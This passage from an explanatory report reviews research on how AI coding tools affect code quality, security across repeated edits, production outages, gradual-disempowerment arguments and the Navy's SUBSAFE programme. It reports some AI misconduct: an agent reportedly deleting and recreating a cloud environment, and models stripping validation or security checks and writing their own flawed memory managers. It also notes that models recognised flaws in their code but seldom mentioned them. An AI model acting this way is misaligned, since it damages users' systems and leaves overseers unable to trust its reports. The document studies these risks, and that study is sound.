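The table gives average effects over the months after adoption. The main method is the one described above. The paper's appendix repeats the analysis with two other methods. One is an older standard method that can give wrong estimates when projects adopt at different times. The other is a cohort method, which estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted in the same month.

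| Outcome | Main method | Older method | Cohort method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +17.8% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | +1.6% (not significant) | −0.3% (not significant) |

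All three methods show that projects added more code, but their results for quality differ. He and colleagues suggest that the cohort method may lack the power to detect a real effect, since many of the monthly groups were small. Low power can't be the whole explanation, because the main and cohort methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either complexity or warnings. For complexity, the intervals calculated from the published standard errors are +27% to +57% with the main method and −23% to +20% with the cohort method.

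The main method also adjusts for each project's size and activity month by month, while the cohort method uses only their values before adoption. Statisticians disagree about which is better here, and He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results. The evidence that Cursor raised complexity is therefore moderate, and weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

It is less surprising that the increases in warnings and complexity lasted, because both are totals for the whole codebase. They stay high after the burst of writing ends unless somebody removes or simplifies the code. Writing the same amount of similar code by hand would also increase both.

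### Code size and the feedback from complexity

To separate the effect of having more code from the effect of having worse code, He and colleagues fitted a second model. It predicts a project's figures each month from the previous month's figures, the project's size and whether it had adopted Cursor. A codebase 10% larger had about 8% more warnings, and after accounting for size, Cursor made no significant difference to warnings. But it still increased complexity by 9%. This isn't directly comparable with the 41.6% in the table, because the second model controls for the previous month's complexity. Still, because the model also accounts for size, the 9% suggests that Cursor's code was more complex than other code.

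The same model suggests that complexity slows later work. The relationship between complexity C in one month and lines added L in the next is roughly

L is proportional to C^(−0.718)

if size and the model's other variables stay the same. Doubling complexity therefore multiplies the lines added by 2^(−0.718), or 0.61, a fall of 39%. (The paper gives the fall as 64.5%, apparently because 2^0.718 is 1.645.)

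This feedback is too weak to explain why the burst of speed ended. Cursor multiplies output by 2.84 in this model, so complexity would have to rise to about 4.3 times its original level to cancel the gain. The measured rise of 41.6% would reduce output by only about 22%. He and colleagues think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The projects did continue to add more code than expected in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction file.

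Lines added are also a poor measure of progress, because a team that needs fewer lines for the same feature has not slowed down. Commits hardly rose on average even while projects used Cursor.

The study by He and colleagues compared Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which often included GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so the results don't measure the effect of using AI compared with using none. The projects used models from 2024 and 2025. Today's models are much more capable, but they don't necessarily write simpler code, and a new study would have to measure whether they do.

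### How long AI-introduced problems last

Project-level figures don't show which problems AI introduced. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits whose records named one of five AI tools. The commits came from 6,299 popular repositories, which store a project's code and its history. They ran code checkers on the files just before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project.

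About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained at the end of the study. The survival rate was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If the groups are otherwise similar, people fix or remove most problems early and leave the rest alone.

Nearly 90% of the problems were *code smells*, signs of poor maintainability such as unused variables. The AI commits removed slightly more of these than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed.

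The most common correctness problem was a reference to an undefined name. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later. Unlike the agent's edit to parse_crontab in SWE-Maintain, Copilot's edit was wrong from the start, and a simple automatic check could have caught it.

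Liu and colleagues did not track problems in human commits, so we can't tell whether 22.7% is high. The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, but the number of AI commits was also growing fast, so the total would have risen even if newer commits had each introduced fewer problems.

### Bug fixes and reverts after merging

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted it. At any given age, agents' lines were 1.11 times as likely as human lines to be changed or deleted. The confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so the study found no clear difference but can't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

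The reasons for the changes did differ. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of only about 13 lines in every thousand. The relative difference was substantial. After adjusting for the repository and file type, Xia and Miller estimated that the bug-fix rate for agents' lines was 1.51 times the human rate (interval 1.06 to 2.16).

They also found signs that the burden grows with use. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The odds for human commits rose by a similar amount, so people were doing some of the extra repairs. But developers may hand more work to agents during hectic periods that would have produced more bugs anyway.

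Code review seemed to matter a little. For each 10-point increase in the share of changes merged without review, the rate at which developers changed agents' lines, relative to human lines, rose by about 6%. This rate includes all changes, not only bug fixes. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects. They also say that limited testing was associated with a higher relative rate, but their results show a higher rate in projects that changed test files more often, though this association was not significant.

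*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can accept or reject) opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The study looked for reverts, commits that undo earlier ones, in the 90 days after each merge.

| Author of the pull request | Reverted within 90 days | Difference from human rate |
|---|---|---|
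| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Not significant |
| Cursor | 11.4% | Not significant |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | Not significant |
| Devin | 14.5% | Higher |

Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. One weakness of the comparison is that all the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which supplied fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests. Codex may have done well partly because its users gave it easier tasks or worked on projects that rarely revert changes.

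He also found no extra maintenance per changed line, and Claude Code had the lowest figure. But for each pull request, he counted later commits only to the file it had changed most, then divided by the number of lines changed in all files. Claude Code's pull requests were typically about eight times as large as the others, which lowers its figure regardless of code quality.

### How measurement choices change the result

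*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much the results depend on choices such as what to count and which projects to compare. It analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways, varying these choices.

The share of an agent's work that survives can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by pull request or by line. Suppose an agent writes nine pull requests of 10 lines each, which nobody touches again, and one of 910 lines, which somebody rewrites entirely. Then 90% of the pull requests survive, but only 9% of the lines do.

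Researchers also have to choose whether to treat lines as independent. Deleting a 5,000-line module that an agent wrote is one decision, but treating its lines as independent counts it as 5,000 pieces of evidence. The estimated difference between agents and people may stay the same, but it will look far more certain than it is.

Rahman and colleagues' result for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, depended on whether they treated lines of code from the same project as independent. When they did, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects. When they allowed for those lines being related, this held in only 3, no more than would occur by chance. Comparisons within the same projects showed no difference.

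The result was more consistent for agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot in this sample. Their code tended to last longer than human code, and almost none of the 88 analyses found the reverse.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated the designs of five earlier studies on their own data, and each result changed with a single choice. Like Xia and Miller, they found no overall difference in how long code lasted within projects. But whether agents' code needed more bug fixes depended on how they identified bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with it about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed well with one author's check of 100 commits. Their finding of extra bug fixes is plausible, but it needs confirmation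 with other classifiers and projects.

Even a perfect measure of code survival would be weak evidence of global properties. Developers may leave a line alone because it works well, or because they don't understand it and are afraid to touch it. By this measure, Debian's edit to OpenSSL would have looked very successful, because nobody corrected it for twenty months.

### Google's C++ code

The studies that follow open-source code after merging use labels on commits or pull requests to identify who wrote it, but these labels miss AI-written code that developers pasted in. As developers write code, Google records whether a person or an AI tool produced each piece. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, used these records to study changes from April 2025 to April 2026.

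In C++, a language common in programs that must run fast, the AI code had more problems than human code with coupling and with the interfaces between parts. It also made more unnecessary copies of data, and used custom loops where Google's programmers had already written faster standard functions. Tran and colleagues associate these patterns with 5 to 8% higher use of computing resources.

This resembles the slow loss of margin in the web service example. The code had passed review and was running in production. A few per cent of extra work in one function is easy to overlook, but it adds up to a lot of hardware across a company's data centres. The researchers compared functions that had been edited a similar amount, but developers may have chosen AI for different kinds of function, which could explain part of the gap.

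When the researchers had an agent rewrite 50 functions, telling it about the common problems reduced the targeted warnings by 11.1%.

### Studies that found no harm to maintainability

None of these field studies randomly assigned developers to use AI. Borg and colleagues' *Echoes of AI* (2025) is a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random to develop further without AI.

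This design measures maintainability directly, by testing how well another person can change the code. The second group worked slightly faster on the AI-assisted programs, and their code scored slightly higher on an automatic quality rating, but neither difference was significant overall. Because assignment was random, busier teams or a sudden burst of work can't explain the result, as they might in the Cursor study.

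The experiment is good evidence that one AI-assisted feature, written under a developer's supervision, doesn't make the next change much harder. It is weaker evidence about hundreds of changes in a row, or about agents that work mostly alone. SWE-Maintain likewise found little structural harm after one or two small edits, but neither study settles what happens over long sequences of edits.

In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) contrast Borg's result with a study of 2,755 repositories by Xu and colleagues, who associated AI adoption with more rework and more review effort. Both results could be right, because an experiment with a fixed task holds the amount of code roughly steady. In a real project, people who can write code faster may also write more of it, and somebody has to review and maintain it.

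Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in architectural smells, which are recurring design problems such as circular dependencies. This finding bears more directly on architecture erosion than Cursor's extra warnings do, since many of those concern names and leftover code. But a count of smells can miss some damage. In the six-module example, the first new call sharply raised the propagation cost without creating a circular dependency.

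Developers are more worried than these null results would suggest. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh who use AI tools, and 68.6% agreed that AI-generated solutions may harm a system's architecture in the long term. The question was about a possible risk, so the answers don't show how often such harm occurs.

### Production failures blamed on AI-written code

If AI edits were degrading many systems unnoticed, we might expect some of them to fail in use. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. This is a reason to look for cases, but weak evidence of how common they are, because "linked to" is vague and Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if people worry about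 bugs.

The best-known reports concern Amazon, which disputes them. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud service in December 2025 by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon blamed human error. Even if the report is right, the outage came from a single destructive action rather than gradual erosion.

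Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools directly, and that its cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Without the full investigations, outsiders can't determine how much AI tools contributed to the outages.

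A smaller failure in 2025, at the AI programming service sketch.dev, has a clearer cause. A language model changed "break" to "continue" while moving code from one file to another. *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this turned error handling into an infinite loop, which crashed the system. A reviewer usually sees moved code as a block deleted in one place and a block added in another, so a single changed word is easy to miss. Hudson had a similar problem with Debian's patch.

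Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, lost more in February 2026, when its software valued a token called cbETH at $1.12 instead of its market price of about $2,200. Traders exploited the error, leaving Moonwell with about $1.8 million of debt that it could not recover. The mistake came from a pull request that a Moonwell developer had written with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

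The AI's share of the blame is unclear. The security auditor who first attributed the error to Claude later said that a senior developer could have made the same mistake (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*). Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to another wrong price in November 2025. A check that rejected any price far below the previous one would probably have stopped the February error, whoever wrote the code.

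The failures at sketch.dev and Moonwell each came from one faulty edit. There seems to be no well-documented production failure caused by the gradual accumulation of AI edits that were each acceptable alone. The closest is Every's *When your vibe coded app goes viral and then goes down*, in which a developer describes how an app he built with OpenAI's Codex went down after it became popular. He writes that coding models often fix the local issue without looking for the root cause, so the code risks becoming "a patchwork of hot fixes". This describes the mechanism well, but it is one person's impression, not an investigation of the failure.

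The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen. Companies seldom publish full investigations, and investigators usually look for the change that triggered a failure, not the hundreds of earlier changes that used up the margin. Heavy use of coding agents is also recent, whereas Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals over more than a decade.

AI can also contribute to failures without writing the faulty code. Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that in November 2026, IT teams were rushing to install patches for security flaws that AI had discovered, and some of the patches caused outages. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage. A team that installs 10 patches a month can expect about one outage every ten months. If AI finds enough flaws to require 50 patches a month, the team can expect one about every two months,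 even though each patch is as reliable as before.

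## Security lost through rounds of AI improvement, and the route to large-scale harm

Developers ask AI models to patch known flaws, but they also ask them to make working code faster, simpler or just better, often several times in a row. Two experiments tested how ten rounds of such requests affect code that starts out well protected.

### Ten rounds of improvement

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) began with ten pieces of C and Java code for security-critical jobs, such as storing passwords. Scanners (tools that search code for known insecure patterns) and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. OpenAI's GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions, and nobody corrected the code between rounds.

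The average number of vulnerabilities per version rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. The abstract also reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the paper doesn't give the baseline. It can't be the original code, which had none.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used the same four kinds of request and the same number of rounds on 24 Python and Java programs, which averaged 124 lines and had 5 to 20 tests each. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 series of edits ended with more scanner warnings than they began with.

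| Request | Vulnerabilities found, Shukla and colleagues | Of which critical | Series ending with more warnings, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| "Improve" it, without saying how | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

The last column is a little unreliable. The design implies 24 series for each request, so the four rates should average 43.7%, but they average 41.0%.

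Requests for new features did the most damage in both experiments, but this is weak evidence of erosion, because new code can have flaws of its own even if every old protection survives. Requests for speed provide better evidence. In the first round of one of Shukla and colleagues' series, GPT-4o tried to speed up the code by removing the checks that stop a program from using memory outside its allotted space. By the seventh round, the model had written its own memory manager, which had several serious flaws.

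Asking for better security helped in 27% of rounds, mostly the early ones. In later rounds the model tended to add complications, such as extra layers of encryption, or to replace standard cryptographic functions with its own faulty ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested three other models: GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Between 4.2% and 10.5% of their series ended with more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which includes minor warnings. The average number of serious vulnerabilities per program hardly changed, so most programs did not get worse by this measure.

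### A deleted validation step

Scanners can miss some losses altogether. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked the model to "simplify the code" of a program that looks things up in a database. The model deleted a function that checked the user's input. A minimal version of the change, with invented details, looks like this:

```
before:   validate_user_input(name)
          db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])

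after:    db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

The question mark keeps the name separate from the command, so the database can't execute user input as an instruction. That protection remained in place, and two scanners reported nothing new. A test that looks up an ordinary name would also pass.

The program was still safe against the most obvious attack, but it had lost a layer of defence. If a later edit joins the name directly to the text of the command, an attacker can type instructions to the database, and the function that might have rejected them is gone. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o had made an edit of this kind by the fourth round of general improvements. A scanner would probably catch the later edit, because joining text into a command is a well-known mistake, but removing other protections leaves no such recognisable pattern. In another of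 Chen and colleagues' examples, a request for speed led the model to discard error reports silently, and the scanner accepted that too.

To test whether scanning could prevent the damage, Chen and colleagues ran a scanner after every round and rejected changes that caused new warnings. With GPT-5-Nano, the share of series that ended with more serious warnings fell from 11.5% to zero. But a separate AI reviewer found weakened security in 20.8% of the series, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing a scan leads a model to treat its code as safe and attempt bolder changes.

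The percentages correspond to 20 and 12 series out of 96, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was back to 12.5% with tests and the scanner together, and 22.9% with tests alone. The experiment is fairly good evidence that scanners and tests miss this kind of loss, if the AI reviewer judged it correctly, but weak evidence that scanning makes it worse. The figure fell to 2.1% when Chen and colleagues' own system also rejected changes that removed listed protections.

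### When repeated repair improves security

Security can improve over repeated rounds when the model has a definite target. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) adapted Shukla and colleagues' design to files that describe cloud servers and their settings. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, received a scanner's error messages and had up to five rounds to correct the files. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to 83%.

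Some repairs undid earlier protections. In 13.8% of the series, a check that had passed in one round failed in the next. The figure falls to 3.3% if it includes only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, but this stricter count would miss a repair that left one of two storage areas unencrypted. More than a third of the losses in the broader count were reversed in later rounds.

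In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five AI coding assistants write a login system, compare it with US government guidelines on passwords and sessions, and fill the gaps. This gave more complete protection than putting the guidelines in the first request. But the study tested only one round of review, and the researchers judged the result by the same guidelines the assistants had received.

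### Do late-2026 models copy old flaws?

No one seems to have repeated the ten-round experiments with the models of late 2026. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which tests a single step. They removed a piece of security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. They checked the agents' code by running an input known to trigger the original flaw.

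When the similar code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell for all five models, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. The largest fall was for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91% to 42%. The other models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, reduced the gap but did not close it. The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a separate web application next to existing ones. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

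The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether the code they had just written contained bugs, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, but they seldom mentioned it unless asked.

Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a template for more. How far this goes depends on what agents do when a project contains both secure and insecure examples, which the experiment did not test. Take GPT-5.6 Sol's figures, and let x be the insecure share of the similar code already in a project. If the risk rises in proportion to x, then

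insecure share of new code = 0.09 + 0.49x

The share of insecure code in the project settles when new code is as insecure as the old, at x = 0.09/0.51, or about 18%. Copying would then roughly double the basic rate of 9%, and a project that started above 18% would improve. But if agents follow whatever most of the existing code does, a project that starts mostly secure settles at about 9% and one that starts mostly insecure settles at 58%. These rates are all too high for ordinary code, because Sun and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a mistake.

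### From eroded code to catastrophe

Some people worry that erosion of this kind could cause a catastrophe even if no person or AI system intends any harm. Suppose many electricity companies use the same model to maintain their control software. They ask it to simplify the code, and it removes limit checks that look redundant because other code normally keeps the values within range. The software still passes every test. Months later, a storm pushes the values out of range in many places at once. The checks are missing in all of them, and the engineers who have to restore power have never read the code.

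This scenario is invented. It first assumes that AI makes more edits than people can review. Anthropic disclosed in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If reading one engineer's daily code took 15 minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take more than 11 hours.

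At Google DeepMind, by contrast, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, the company reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But someone who steers a change may not have read all of it, let alone considered its effect on the whole system. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, with automatic monitoring to detect misbehaviour, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. This monitoring may not detect an edit made in good faith that removes a useful check.

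The scenario also requires the same mistake to occur in many systems. Suppose 1,000 organisations each face a 1% chance that an AI edit removes a particular protection. On average, ten of them will lose it. If the risks are independent, the chance that 50 or more will lose it is practically zero. If one model makes identical edits for all of them, there is a 99% chance that none lose the protection and a 1% chance that all do. Real models fall between these two cases, since the same model can solve the same task securely one time and insecurely the next.

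Using several suppliers reduces this risk less than one might hope. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short programming tasks. Most of the models failed to prevent log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's records.

The edits can cause serious harm only if they reach safety mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' examples show that this can happen, at least in small programs. Edits deleted validation, discarded errors and, after somebody asked for an "administrator shortcut", let users bypass a permission check. AI companies have safety mechanisms too, such as model evaluations and security audits, and 金融界 reports that Claude now takes part in both at Anthropic. If somebody asked for a faster evaluation program and the new version ignored errors, a crashed test might look like a pass.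 There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Finally, the scenario assumes that few people understand the whole system well enough to notice the loss or repair it quickly. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent changed a basic rule of a 717,000-line program. The work affected 189 files, and no human reviewed the code. The agent's first plan covered 110 files. It checked the plan against the code fourteen times, made about 85 corrections and found 50 more files that would need changing. So the agent did not understand the whole program at first either, although repeated checking helped a great deal.

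One case can't show that human understanding is declining in general. According to Huamani, Anthropic has warned that people may find AI systems harder to understand and control once models help speed up AI development, but this warning is not a measurement. To measure a decline in understanding, researchers could ask maintainers each year to predict which parts of their system a change will affect, then check whether their predictions get worse.

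Even if all this is true, a catastrophe would require many failures to combine without anything independent stopping them. Electricity networks have protective relays that disconnect equipment without waiting for the central control software, and hospitals have generators. None of the experiments bears on whether such backups would work, and this is probably the weakest part of the argument.

### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

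The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a broader version of this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts *decisive* risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, with *accumulative* risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. Her examples include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. A society may survive each one alone, but they interact, and a society that has lost enough resilience can collapse after a shock it would once have absorbed. Eroded software would be one such harm, since it makes attacks easier and failures harder to contain.

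An accumulative collapse, like drift, is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Testing the idea beforehand would require choosing a measure of resilience, such as how long it takes to restore essential services after an outage, and showing that it is getting worse.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over institutions without any accident. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems replace people in these roles one by one, each replacement may be sensible, but institutions will have less and less reason to respond to what people want. Losses in one area can then spread to others, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

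Software has a parallel. A programmer who changes code by hand has to learn something about it, and may notice a problem that nobody asked them to look for. When an agent takes over the work, that informal check is lost. But this is only an analogy. The coding experiments don't show whether a government would neglect its citizens if it no longer needed their labour. Citizens can also vote for laws that protect their influence, and a codebase has no equivalent.

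### Objections

The main objections to the software version concern how many hidden flaws exist at any one time. In a steady state, that number is

hidden flaws = edits per month × share of edits that leave one × months until somebody repairs it

If an organisation makes 1,000 edits a month, 0.5% of those edits leave a hidden flaw, and each flaw lasts 20 months, the organisation will have about 100 hidden flaws at any one time. With 45 times as many edits, it would have about 4,500, unless the share of edits that leave a flaw or the time each flaw lasts also fell.

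People notice and repair most software faults, and small failures often teach engineers how to prevent large ones. This gives less protection against flaws that cause no trouble until conditions change. Debian's weak keys lasted for twenty months, and the defect in Microsoft's gateways lay dormant from July to November. If many copies of a flaw depend on the same rare condition, they may all fail together, with no small failure first.

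Models are also improving, which should reduce the share of edits that leave a flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest models in every family wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest ones did. But every family's newest models still wrote some code that worked but was insecure. Some of the newest models from OpenAI and Google made memory and arithmetic mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. The models wrote single functions from scratch, so the results don't show how well they preserve existing protections.

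The most persuasive objection is that agents can also find and repair flaws at scale, which shortens the time that flaws last. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to produce an input that triggers a described vulnerability, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Agents tested on CyberGym have also found unknown flaws and incomplete patches in real software. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic files for IPO* that Anthropic has used Mythos with partners to find and close security holes. In the example above, cutting the life of a flaw from 20 months to two and halving the share of faulty edits would reduce the number of hidden flaws from 4,500 to 225. That is still more than the original 100, but 45 times as much work would be getting done.

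Sun and colleagues' results suggest that an easy first step is to have the agent review its code before it finishes. If it repaired every flaw it recognised, about 70% of all flaws would disappear. However, they tested recognition only on vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code. The skill that CyberGym measures is also useful to attackers. Repair is harder when a protection is missing, because there may be no input that makes the program fail today.

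The last objection is that no catastrophe has yet happened in this way. For AI-written code, the record is too short to prove much. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of two years without one. The longer history of software maintained by people is better evidence. Decades of erosion and careless repair have led to expensive outages and some deaths, but society has coped with them. However, those systems changed more slowly than AI-written code does, and their mistakes came from thousands of different programmers.

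## Keeping a property through many changes: SUBSAFE and rule checks for coding agents

A global property can survive a long series of repairs. For more than sixty years the US Navy has overhauled and modified its nuclear submarines under a programme called SUBSAFE, which aims to keep them watertight and able to surface after a flood. The Navy wrote that property down, listed the parts it depends on, and requires proof after each job on those parts that they still meet the standard. Researchers have recently tried something similar with coding agents, using tools to check edits against written rules about a program's structure.

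### The loss of Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's account of the probable cause. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all, but Thresher was still sent to sea.

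At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks. Investigators also found that the records of work on the ship were incomplete or missing (Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World*, 2011).

### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of the accident and limited its aim to a watertight hull and working systems to control and recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Leveson thinks SUBSAFE's extra strictness is acceptable because it applies only to the structures and equipment inside a defined boundary. The aim had not widened fifty years after the accident, when Eccles (2013) gave the same two parts in *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*.

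Any job inside the boundary needs a document that states the work and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign it. They must also supply what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that somebody else can verify. Without such evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, however skilled the workers were, as Sullivan explained. Estimates of the probability of failure don't count, because usually nobody can verify them. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical parts at set intervals, since a part can wear out without anyone working on it. (Alaska's mechanics, by contrast, did not have to record wear measurements that were within the limit.)

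Three separate offices share the authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety office audits the work and can challenge the manager or the technical authority. Any of the three offices can stop a certification until the others have dealt with its concern.

A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people, and about 80% come from other SUBSAFE sites. They examine a sample of the records and the installed equipment. The requirements can change, and did 37 times in the first eleven years, but the technical authority has to approve any exception for a particular ship.

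The SUBSAFE programme still drifted. A review in the mid-1980s found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of hard requirements. Until then, auditors had examined only individual ships. Since 1986 they have also audited the organisations that do the work, and every two years they audit headquarters.

### Safety as an enforced constraint

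Leveson uses SUBSAFE to illustrate a general theory. Safety engineers have mostly tried to stop parts from failing. She proposes that they write down constraints on how the whole system may behave, then make somebody at each level responsible for enforcing them on the level below and checking whether this works. On this view, an accident can happen even if no part breaks. Fighters shot down the two Black Hawks over Iraq although all the aircraft were in working order.

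Her account of Walkerton, a town in Ontario, describes what happens when the levels do not enforce a constraint. In May 2000, *E. coli* bacteria in the town's water killed several people. Since 1994, the province's guidelines had called for continuous monitoring of wells that surface water could contaminate, including Walkerton's Well 5. But the environment ministry had no programme for reviewing existing wells and did not tell its inspectors to look for vulnerable ones. The men who ran the well lacked the training to recognise the danger, and the commissioners above them focused mainly on finances.

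Warnings from a laboratory did not help either. From January to April 2000, it told the ministry five times that it had found bacteria in the water. Ministry staff telephoned the town's water utility, accepted its assurance that it was fixing the problem, and did not inform the local medical officer, although the law required them to.

Like accounts of drift, the theory is easy to apply in hindsight. It is more useful before an accident, when using it requires engineers to state what must stay true and who will check it. But they can only do this for constraints they think of, and nobody had written one down for OpenSSL's random pool.

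### How much one record can prove

The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, wrote that this was true for SUBSAFE's first 50 years, and NAVSEA, the command that runs it, was still making the claim at the 59th anniversary of the accident. Testimony to the Senate Energy Committee overstated the record by claiming that the Navy had lost no submarine in 48 years. Scorpion was lost in 1968 with 99 people aboard, but it was not certified because the Navy had postponed the required inspections to get it back to sea sooner.

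Leveson lists fifteen submarines that the Navy lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963 (Sullivan counts sixteen). At that rate, it would have lost about sixteen more in the next 50 years, and the chance of losing none would be less than one in a million. So something changed, but SUBSAFE was not the only change. Most of those losses involved older kinds of submarine. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine lost, so we can estimate the rate of the accidents that SUBSAFE addresses from only one case. If the true rate was one in 30 years, there would be a 19% chance of 50 years without such an accident, even without SUBSAFE.

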